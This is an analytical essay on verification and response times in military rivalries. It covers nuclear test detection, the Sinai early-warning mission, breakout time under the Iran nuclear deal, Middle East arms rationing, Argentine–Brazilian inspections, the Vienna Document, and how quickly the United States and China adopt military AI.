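On-site inspections are the last resort. Under the treaty, a council of members would decide on a request within four days, and the team would arrive within six days of the request. That is faster than any of the test replies in the table above. But unlike inspections of nuclear fuel plants, these cannot happen yet, because the treaty has never entered into force. It still needs ratification by nine of 44 named states, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

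The network is much less reliable for small explosions. The CTBTO says that it can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. At some sites, analysts can identify smaller tests by comparing a new signal with those of known past tests. Outside stations recorded no clear seismic trace of India's two explosions of 13 May 1998, which India put at 200 and 600 tonnes.

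A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies report, which found that such "decoupling" had once reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt and would probably reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. A muffled 300-tonne test in rock would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

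### The exchange of 2025–26

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Vladimir Putin had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither trial involved a nuclear explosion, and it was not clear whether Trump meant tests that did. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 2 November that there would be no nuclear explosions.

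On 5 November, without waiting for a fuller explanation, Putin told his ministries to submit proposals on whether to prepare tests. At the same meeting, the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, made almost exactly the argument from fielding time. He said that preparations take from several months to several years, so Russia would lose the chance of "a timely response" if it did nothing now, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian defense chief calls for immediate preparations for nuclear testing*. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, wanted preparations to begin at once, and The Barents Observer reported him saying that the Arctic test site could be ready at short notice.

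Putin chose a milder response. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told TASS that the president had ordered officials to consider whether preparations were advisable, not to begin them. Russia would not test as long as other countries refrained. Like President Roca's standing promise to outbuy Chile, this settled the reply in advance, but Russia tied its reply to an actual explosion instead of an announcement. Ordering the study let Putin respond visibly within a week while committing to very little.

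In February 2026 the United States described the Chinese testing it thought it was matching. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret muffled test at Lop Nur, its former test site, on 22 June 2020, and of preparing tests of hundreds of tons. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was almost certainly a single explosion. The event was about 450 miles from the station, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the charge an outright lie.

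A government with an alarm like this needs an outsider who can check it, but in this case outsiders could not determine what had happened. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for anyone to identify the cause. Rusten adds that the events were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

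A common rule for hard rock, which is unreliable for events this small, equates magnitude 2.75 with an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tonnes. If China had muffled a test by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been about 100 to 200 tonnes. The signal fits a secret test of the kind DiNanno described, but it also fits a small chemical blast or a minor earthquake. Inspectors might have settled the matter in the summer of 2020, but any xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days, had decayed by the time of the accusation more than five years later.

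The threshold matters because the two sides now have different triggers. Russia says it will answer a test, and a full-scale American test would be obvious to everyone. The United States says it may answer explosions that only its own intelligence agencies claim to have identified. Yeaw said in February that the United States would return to testing on an equal basis (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*), and in August he defended preparations to do so (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). If the United States conducted a test as small as the one it alleges, Russia and China would have the same trouble judging what had happened.

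More than a year after Trump's announcement, no government is known to have replied with an explosion. In October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) found no state openly violating the treaty. In mid-November, Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reported that a Russian envoy had again said Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond to American tests. Outside pressure may have contributed, but there are simpler explanations. A useful American test would take years to prepare, and many members of Congress oppose one. The United States also has more data from past tests than any other country, so it has the most to lose if others resume testing.

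Several proposals would help the three governments better check an alarm before the treaty enters into force. Rusten suggests neutron detectors at the former test sites, which independent scientists or the CTBTO could help run. The detectors could show whether an experiment had set off a self-sustaining chain reaction and, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, reveal little about the weapon. Washington and Beijing were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in October 2026, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia the next month, practising the on-site inspections that the treaty does not yet let them carry out.

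## Can outside inspectors and arms suppliers give rivals more time?

Outsiders have given rivals more time in several disputes, but only while the important governments kept cooperating. From 1976 to 1980, American civilians watched two mountain passes in the Sinai desert for Egypt and Israel, until a peace treaty made this unnecessary. The 2015 nuclear deal raised the time Iran would need to make fuel for one bomb to about a year, and kept it there for about three and a half years. Western governments limited arms sales to the Middle East from 1950 until the Soviet bloc sold Egypt weapons that they had refused to sell it.

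The table compares these cases with an inspection agency in South America and a set of European rules about military exercises.

| Arrangement | Time gained | Cost | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American posts in Sinai, 1976–80 | An hour or so of extra warning of an attack | $92.7 million | Closed after a peace treaty, and a successor remains |
| Iran nuclear deal, from 2016 | Time to make fuel for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year | Relief from sanctions | The United States left in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from July 2019 |
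| Western arms rationing, 1950–55 | Just over five years of fairly small purchases | Little money, but influence in Egypt | A Soviet-backed sale ended it |
| Argentine–Brazilian inspections, from 1992 | Earlier warning if either country diverts nuclear material | A few million dollars a year | Still working |
| Vienna Document in Europe, from 1990 | 42 days' notice of large exercises | Little money | Russia used its loopholes, then largely stopped cooperating |

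### Watching the Sinai passes

Egypt surprised Israel in October 1973 by attacking across the Suez Canal. Two years later Israel still held most of the Sinai, including the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks crossing the peninsula. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) quotes Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, as saying in March 1975 that Israel needed 12 hours' warning of an attack and would have only six under the proposed withdrawal.

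The September 1975 agreement was meant to replace the lost warning. Israel left the passes but kept its electronic listening station there, and Egypt built one of its own with $13 million from the United States. About 4,000 UN troops held a buffer zone. On its own side of the zone, each army could keep no more than 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces. American aircraft photographed the area every seven to ten days.

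Both governments also wanted Americans on the ground in the passes. Israel remembered that UN observers had left the Sinai in 1967 when Egypt told them to. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the agreement, said the United States had not sought the job and took it only when it was clear there would be no agreement otherwise, according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a State Department history.

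The mission had at most 200 civilians. Congress, wary after Vietnam, barred serving military and intelligence staff, so a Texas electronics company ran the equipment and a few diplomats supervised it. The mission installed four sensor fields in four days, one at each end of each pass. Most of the 200 to 300 sensors were seismic detectors that could pick up a vehicle at 500 metres and a person at 50. Technicians set them in lines of three running away from the road. A heavy vehicle also set off the sensors farther from the road, which gave a rough idea of its weight. Other sensors detected sound, moving metal, pressure on a buried cable or a break in an infrared beam.

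When a sensor raised an alarm, operators in three watch stations looked for the cause with telescopes and night-vision equipment, while a video camera covered the fourth sensor field. If they saw a violation, they radioed the base camp, where a diplomat signed a report. Teletypes sent it to the Israeli government, the Egyptian defence ministry and the UN at the same time, sometimes within five minutes. A commission of Egyptians and Israelis under a UN chairman met every month to settle complaints.

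Because the report went to everyone at once, neither side would reply to something the other had not yet heard about. The equipment also avoided much of the conflict between transparency and security. The sensors were old, unclassified models, many of them designs used in Vietnam, and they transmitted without encryption, so neither army had much reason to suspect they were collecting secrets. When the Americans inspected the two listening stations, they checked for weapons and counted staff but did not examine the electronics. On their first visit to the Israeli station, they found several forbidden weapons, and Israel had removed these by the time the inspectors returned three days later.

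The mission had to check each alarm before reporting it, because the sensors went off about 200 times a day. Many alarms came from authorised traffic, since about 6,000 vehicles entered the fields each month, and others came from sonic booms, gazelles and camels. In almost four years the mission reported 90 violations, all minor, or about one for every 3,200 alarms. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and could not identify the aircraft in 19 cases or the people in two. The Israeli total was high partly because the eastern sensors lay close to the Israeli line.

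The mission also explained activity that could be mistaken for an attack. Early on, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed. The Americans quickly told both sides what the noise was.

The sensors alone gave little warning. The passes are about 25 and 30 kilometres long, so an armoured column moving at 20 kilometres an hour would have needed 75 to 90 minutes to reach the Israeli side. Most of the hours of warning Peres wanted had to come from Israel's own listening station, the width of the buffer zone and the limits on nearby forces. Ensio Siilasvuo, a Finnish general who led the UN peacekeepers, thought the posts added very little security. Vannoni replies that control of small places can decide a war, and that the posts covered the most dangerous one.

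The American presence in the Sinai may have mattered more than the sensors. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) found that the mission had met the terms Congress set. Vannoni quotes the auditors' view that surveillance and reporting were "of secondary importance to the actual American presence". Far fewer people could have run the system, but the U.S. government wanted the larger staff there.

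Vannoni, who worked at a laboratory that promotes this kind of monitoring, calls the mission a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. President Sadat's 1977 trip to Jerusalem and American aid to both countries probably contributed more. The mission did not slow either side's arms purchases, and the United States later became a large supplier to both. But the mission made a surprise attack harder, which gave both governments a better reason to wait before reacting to an alarm.

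The posts closed on 25 January 1980, and the mission spent two more years inspecting forces while Israel withdrew. The UN force's mandate had lapsed in July 1979 because of Soviet opposition, so Egypt, Israel and the United States created the Multinational Force and Observers, which took over in April 1982. *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, attributes the force's survival to continued support from Egypt and Israel. But in July 2025 a senior Israeli official told Israel Hayom (2025) that Egypt had refused to let the inspectors examine tunnels it was building in the Sinai.

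### How the Iran deal bought a year

A state with uranium and enough centrifuges can make bomb fuel much faster than other governments can agree on a response. Negotiators therefore designed the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

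Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas. According to JINSA (2022), a Washington group critical of the deal, breakout time depends on the size of the existing stock, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges.

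Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To turn *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of leftovers, the centrifuges must do this much work:

*W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x/(1 − x)]*

Here *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, leftovers and feed. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms at 90 per cent, takes roughly 4,730 units of work if Iran starts with natural uranium but only 1,460 if it starts with reactor-grade uranium at 3.67 per cent. Most of the work comes early, so a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium is more than two-thirds of the way to the fuel for a bomb.

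Before the deal, Iran had 7,154 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to the Washington Institute, and was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges. The deal cut the stock to 300 kilograms for 15 years and the enriching centrifuges to 5,060 for ten years. The table shows a rough calculation of what each limit contributed, assuming that each centrifuge does 0.8 units of work a year and that all switch to bomb fuel on the first day.

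| Uranium stock | Centrifuges | Work needed (units) | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, as before the deal | 9,000 | 1,460 | 2.4 |
| Large, as before the deal | 5,060 | 1,460 | 4.3 |
| 300 kg | 9,000 | 3,940 | 6.6 |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 3,940 | 11.7 |

Neither limit would have been enough alone. The results are close to the usual estimates of breakout time, which are two or three months before the deal and about a year under it. Those estimates depend on the starting point. Harvard's Belfer Center estimated a pre-deal breakout time of four to five months if Iran began with natural uranium and used its 9,000 working centrifuges plus the 1,000 more advanced ones it had installed.

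Outsiders also made the limits harder to reverse. Russia took about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of Iran at the end of 2015. International inspectors put Iran's surplus centrifuges under seal. Brookings noted that Iran had earlier needed two years to install about 11,000 of them.

A year of breakout time helps only if someone notices the attempt early. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could visit the main enrichment plant every day, and its instruments measured the level of enrichment continuously. Inspectors would probably have detected a breakout there within days. Critics worried more about a hidden plant. FPRI (2015), a Philadelphia research institute, warned that Iran might have centrifuges it had never declared. The deal therefore let inspectors track uranium from the mines and centrifuge parts from the workshops, so Iran would have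 needed an entire secret supply chain for a hidden plant. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last up to 24 days.

Suppose inspectors took a month to become suspicious and Iran then used all 24 days. Other governments would have had less than three weeks left with the old breakout time of 2.4 months, but about ten months under the deal. JINSA argued that a breakout time under two months might be too short for the United States and its partners to detect the breakout and respond. These figures exclude the time needed to turn the fuel into a working weapon, which would have added at least some months.

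The gain was designed to be temporary. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks nuclear programmes, expected breakout time to fall after ten years as the limits on advanced centrifuges eased, but it fell sooner because the United States left the agreement.

### After the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits and their reports had reached him. He objected to the deal because it had expiry dates and did not cover Iran's missiles or regional allies. Faster detection could not have resolved those objections.

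Iran waited a year, then announced in May 2019 that it would begin to exceed the limits. It would take further steps from 7 July, and every 60 days after that, unless the remaining parties made up for the American sanctions. It passed the limit on its uranium stock on 1 July (JINSA, *If Time Runs Out Again*, 2019). The 60-day deadlines gave European governments short notice periods in which to make an offer, but they had little to offer because European companies would not risk American penalties to trade with Iran.

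By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. It fell so far because, by the formula, making a bomb's worth from 60 per cent uranium takes only about 62 units of work. The 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the deal could have done that in less than a week.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before Israel attacked, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the 13th, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel had prepared the operation for months, so an inspection that morning would probably not have stopped it. But the attack ended the inspectors' best chance to see the plant. In November 2026 the IAEA still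 did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, and a second war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged nuclear sites again. Destroying centrifuges lengthens breakout time just as removing them does, but nobody can now say by how much. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day of the first attack. After further enrichment, that might be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). If Iran had kept the uranium and one hidden cascade (a linked set) of 174 first-generation centrifuges, it could make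 fuel for the first bomb in a little over five months. A government that assumes the worst therefore has a reason to strike again before checking what Iran still has.

In June 2026 American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Diluting the uranium would restore much of the lost time, and inspectors could confirm that it had been diluted. By late November the talks had stalled over the uranium. Iran refuses to send it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

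### Rationing arms to the Middle East

Inspectors need a country's permission to enter, but suppliers can refuse to sell it weapons without its consent. In 1950, almost all the heavy weapons in the Middle East came from abroad. Israel and its Arab neighbours had signed armistices the year before but had not made peace.

On 25 May 1950 the United States, Britain and France declared that they opposed an arms race between Israel and the Arab states. They would judge each request for arms by what the buyer needed for internal security, self-defence and the defence of the region. The buyer also had to promise not to attack another state. Officials from the three governments compared requests in the Near East Arms Coordinating Committee.

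Delaying both sides equally gives neither one extra time. Fearon's model suggests that rationing arms can still calm a race by limiting how much either side can add before the other responds. Supplying a few tanks at a time posed much less danger than supplying several hundred at once.

The suppliers had other aims, and the phrase "the defence of the region" was broad enough to allow them. Britain equipped Jordan and Iraq under treaties but withheld arms from Egypt during a dispute over the British military base on the Suez Canal. The United States agreed in 1954 to arm Iraq as part of an alliance against the Soviet Union. France grew more willing to sell jets to Israel. Nobody outside the committee checked what its members delivered.

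The system broke down in 1955. On 28 February Israeli troops raided an Egyptian base in Gaza and killed nearly 40 soldiers. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked Washington for weapons, but the Americans wanted payment in dollars, which Egypt was short of. Nasser told them he could buy from Moscow instead, and many officials thought he was bluffing. On 27 September he announced a purchase from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union and would accept payment in cotton. By most accounts, the sale included about 200 aircraft and more than 200 tanks, far more than the committee had let either side buy.

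The first shipments reached Egypt within weeks because the weapons came from existing stocks, much as Argentina had bought half-built cruisers in the 1890s. Israel's leaders feared that they would lose their military advantage once the Egyptians learned to use the weapons. In October 1955 David Ben-Gurion, the defence minister and soon prime minister again, told the army to plan to seize the Straits of Tiran, but the cabinet declined to approve the operation in December. The United States would not itself sell Israel large quantities of weapons, but in June 1956 France secretly agreed to supply about 200 light tanks and 72 jet fighters.

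That agreement came nine months after Nasser's announcement. On 29 October, 13 months after the announcement, Israel attacked Egypt together with Britain and France. The arms sale to Egypt was only one cause of the war, but it made Israeli leaders think that waiting would leave them weaker. They probably had more time than they thought, because Egypt, like the Argentine navy half a century earlier, was receiving equipment faster than it could train crews. Many of its new aircraft had no qualified pilots when the war began.

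France had also hidden its deliveries from its partners. President Eisenhower later recalled that American reconnaissance found about 60 French Mystère fighters in Israel, although France had reported only 24. The rationing system would have had trouble lasting even without the Czech sale, since one of its three members was evading it.

On a visit to Britain in April 1956, Nikita Khrushchev suggested that Moscow might join an arms embargo on the Middle East through the United Nations. The Western powers did not pursue the idea, partly because the embargo would have covered Iraq. Nasser took it seriously, however, and recognised communist China the following month, which historians often explain as a search for a supplier outside the UN. An embargo on a determined buyer works only if it covers every seller, and each new restriction gives the buyer a reason to look for another seller.

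### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil built uranium enrichment plants in secret, outside international inspection. Each told the other's president about its plant before announcing it publicly, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. The warning was short, but it meant that neither government learned of the other's plant from the newspapers. The presidents then visited each other's nuclear sites.

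In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro runs the system. The IAEA inspects alongside them under a separate agreement. It generally aims to detect the diversion of bomb-grade material within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year, so the arrangement shortens the time it takes to detect a diversion but doesn't limit how much uranium either country can enrich.

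The agency costs little to run because it borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. These inspectors have the expertise to understand what they see, and each government learns about the other's plants from its own people. The inspectors could in theory agree to overlook something, which is one reason for the IAEA to take part.

Secrecy has still made inspections difficult. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect their design. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a way to measure the uranium going in and out without seeing the machines. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem, because the navy does not want inspectors to learn about the reactor. Negotiators have been working on special procedures for its fuel since 2022.

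ABACC has outlasted the Iran deal mainly because it had an easier task. In 1979 Argentina and Brazil settled their main quarrel, which was over dams on the Paraná river, and by 1985 civilian governments had replaced the generals. Politicians had largely ended the rivalry, and inspection helped keep it from returning.

### Notice of exercises in Europe

The Vienna Document, which European and North American governments adopted in 1990 and have since revised, requires advance notice of large military exercises. A neighbour that can't tell an exercise from preparations for an invasion may mobilise in reply. Under the 2011 version, a state must give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite foreign observers if at least 13,000 troops take part. Each state also accepts up to three inspections a year, and inspectors may enter within 36 hours of asking.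 The governments inspect one another, so no outside body has to judge whether an exercise is genuine.

The rules have a large loophole, because a government doesn't have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise that surprises its own troops. On 26 February 2014 Russia put about 150,000 soldiers on alert in a snap exercise, and the next day its forces began seizing government buildings in Crimea. Governments can also keep the declared numbers low. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise in 2017, just below the threshold for observers, and several Western governments believed the true number was much higher.

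States may also demand that another state explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine made this demand of Russia on 11 February 2022, when well over 100,000 Russian troops were near its borders. Russia gave no explanation and refused to attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested. The refusal was a warning, as Japan's silence about its battleships had been in 1938, but it came less than two weeks before the invasion. Russia has since stopped supplying the annual data on its forces that the document requires.

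## How quickly do states answer each other's military AI?

A military can start using a new commercial AI model within weeks, but acquiring the drones, chips, data and trained people that go with it still takes months or years. How quickly a state can answer another's military AI therefore depends on which of these it has to add. In 2025 and 2026, neither the United States nor China clearly armed in reply to a particular step by the other. American programmes mostly followed commercial releases and the war in Ukraine, while Chinese ones continued a modernisation plan already several years old.

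### What a rival can see

The Soviet Union kept its decision to build the SS-20 secret, but the missile was visible from its first test flight. By contrast, governments tend to announce military AI programmes in speeches and published memos, so a rival may learn of a decision within a day, but it can't easily tell which units have the software or how well it works. A drone looks the same from a satellite before and after an update that lets it pick out targets by itself.

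*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) says that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but experts dispute the accuracy of tests of AI models, and nobody knows how a test score would translate into performance in battle. A government this unsure of a rival's abilities may rely on worst-case forecasts, as American planners did in the 1960s.

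### Fast software, slow hardware

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), ordered officials to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). In China, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and a month later the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. Adapting the software evidently took little time, though displaying a vehicle is an earlier step than putting it into service.

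The table compares the software target with the time other parts of a military AI programme have taken.

| What a military needs | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A new commercial model | American target of January 2026 | 30 days from public release |
| Software trained for one military task | Project Maven, which finds objects in drone video: set up in April 2017, in use in the field by December | About 8 months |
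| An organisation to run it | US Autonomous Warfare Command: announced on 30 September 2026, due to start operating by 1 October 2027 | 12 months |
| Drones in large numbers | The American Replicator programme: promised thousands within two years in August 2023, had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline | More than 24 months |
| Usable data | Catalogues of military data: the Pentagon ordered them in May 2021 and was still enforcing the order in January 2026 | More than 4½ years |
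| Chips | The Taiwanese firm TSMC's factory in Arizona: announced in May 2020, in mass production by late 2024 | About 4½ years |

Staffing and paperwork also slow states down. The Pentagon began phasing in career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons only in September 2026. Approvals for weapons that shoot down drones have been "historically lengthy," according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, and in November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed them up.

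A state can respond only as quickly as it can finish the slowest part of its response. If a government has to build a drone fleet, the 30 days it needs for the software hardly matter, and its rival can watch the fleet grow. But once the drones are in service, a software update can change what they do with almost no warning.

A rival might need two months to put a new model on drones it already has. If a government notices at month 3, its warning time is minus one month, because the software entered service a month earlier. If its own update takes a month, its time to spare is minus two months, and it will be behind for two months even if it responds immediately. A new fleet might take the rival 24 months to build. If the government notices at month 12 and needs 24 months to match the fleet, its time to spare is minus 12 months, and it will be behind for a year.

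So software is more likely to take a government by surprise, but a government that can update its own systems quickly will soon catch up. Such a government may do better to wait for evidence than to arm because of a forecast, much as the British navy once waited for other navies to innovate. Waiting would fail if a two-month lead could decide a war. A lead in sorting drone video probably couldn't, but a lead in AI that could disable an enemy's communications might. The results of Gan's model of an AI pause were also sensitive to the assumed value of a temporary lead.

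Governments can also shorten their fielding time by testing less. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Hegseth openly accepted this kind of risk in his memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. But some requirements are set by law, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the Pentagon's programme managers, presents the 30-day target alongside binding rules that Congress wrote into the defence act for fiscal 2026. The target is therefore better read as an ambition than as a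 measured fielding time.

### American programmes and their motives

The January memo told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It launched seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into new weapons "in hours not years". If Open Arsenal worked, a government would lose most of the time it has to check whether a reply is needed.

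Hegseth called military AI a race and referred to "our adversaries", but named no rival country and cited no foreign programme. He attributed the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* presents the strategy as a way to extend an American lead. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, thought the department had used too little AI, and describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. On this evidence, the department was mainly trying to keep up with American companies.

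Like President Roca's promise to outbuy Chile, Hegseth's 30-day target settles the decision in advance. But Roca was promising to respond to Chile's purchases, whereas the target applies when an American company releases a model. It would still apply if China stopped all its military AI work.

The Autonomous Warfare Command has a different origin. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, he presented it as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. He said "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. The Pentagon had also been struggling to buy cheap drones in quantity and to deal with unidentified drones over American bases. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that it had put its uncrewed systems under a single manager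 in July.

If the command copies Ukraine, the copying was slow, since the announcement came more than four and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November 2026, under which the Pentagon will name a commander by 7 January and start operations by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, though the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has if Congress is slow. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The schedule gives China a year's notice of the organisation, but not of the software it will use.

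Replicator, the 2023 drone programme, was much more clearly a reply to China. When Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it, she said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. But it was a response to many years of Chinese buildup, mostly in conventional weapons, rather than to a Chinese AI programme.

American forces were already using AI heavily in combat by early 2026. AI Frontiers reports that they struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, and that American and Israeli forces used AI to track and sort targets. The war began seven weeks after Hegseth's memo, but the military had been developing such tools since Project Maven in 2017, so the memo probably had little to do with their use in the war.

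### Chinese programmes and their motives

China's leaders plan to adopt AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces, which they call "intelligentization". According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, this officially became part of Xi Jinping's military modernisation in 2020, with a target of 2035. The plan therefore can't be a reply to the American announcements of 2025 and 2026, although those may have affected how fast China pursues it.

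Some of the Chinese military's aims point to an opponent like the United States. According to AI Frontiers, it wants AI that helps commanders attack an enemy's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. It also wants drone swarms to overwhelm defences, and a network that combines data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Recent Chinese wargames have practised deceiving an enemy's AI.

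Other aims are domestic. Chinese leaders want to direct operations from Beijing, and they favour machines that carry out orders from the top. The government also encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The Belfer Center describes how researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations. They may have done so simply because a capable Chinese model was available.

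It is harder to establish what China has fielded. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and robotic ground vehicles, but observers can't tell from a parade how much such machines do without a human operator. Chinese procurement notices may be more informative. Researchers have examined more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's requests for AI-related proposals and found none for AI that would make nuclear decisions. Rivals can learn about planned software from published requests before anyone has written it, which partly makes up for the difficulty of seeing the finished product. However, China could keep its most sensitive requests secret.

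Dates alone can make unrelated steps look like replies. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American commentators soon called it a "Sputnik moment". Three days after the release, President Trump signed the executive order on AI dominance that Hegseth's memo later cited. But Trump's party had promised in 2024 to repeal the previous administration's AI order, so he would almost certainly have acted anyway. Similarly, China published a national AI plan in 2017, three months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, but a plan that covered the whole economy probably took longer than that to prepare.

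### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and said that a state adopting it is not necessarily racing anyone. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two states are in an arms race when their rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in a race is above 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

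More recent figures are higher but measure different things. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of its roughly $960 billion request. That includes the drones as well as their software, but excludes AI unrelated to autonomous systems. The Belfer Center cites estimates that military AI spending worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The 2022 figure is lower than Bloomberg's for the United States alone two years earlier, so the two estimates must cover different things.

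Wallace's test would also miss a race in a cheap technology. If AI takes 0.7 per cent of a defence budget and a government doubles its AI spending three years in a row, the increases add less than 3 per cent to the total budget in any of those years. The test was designed for battleships and missiles, which took a large enough share of military spending to show up in the total.

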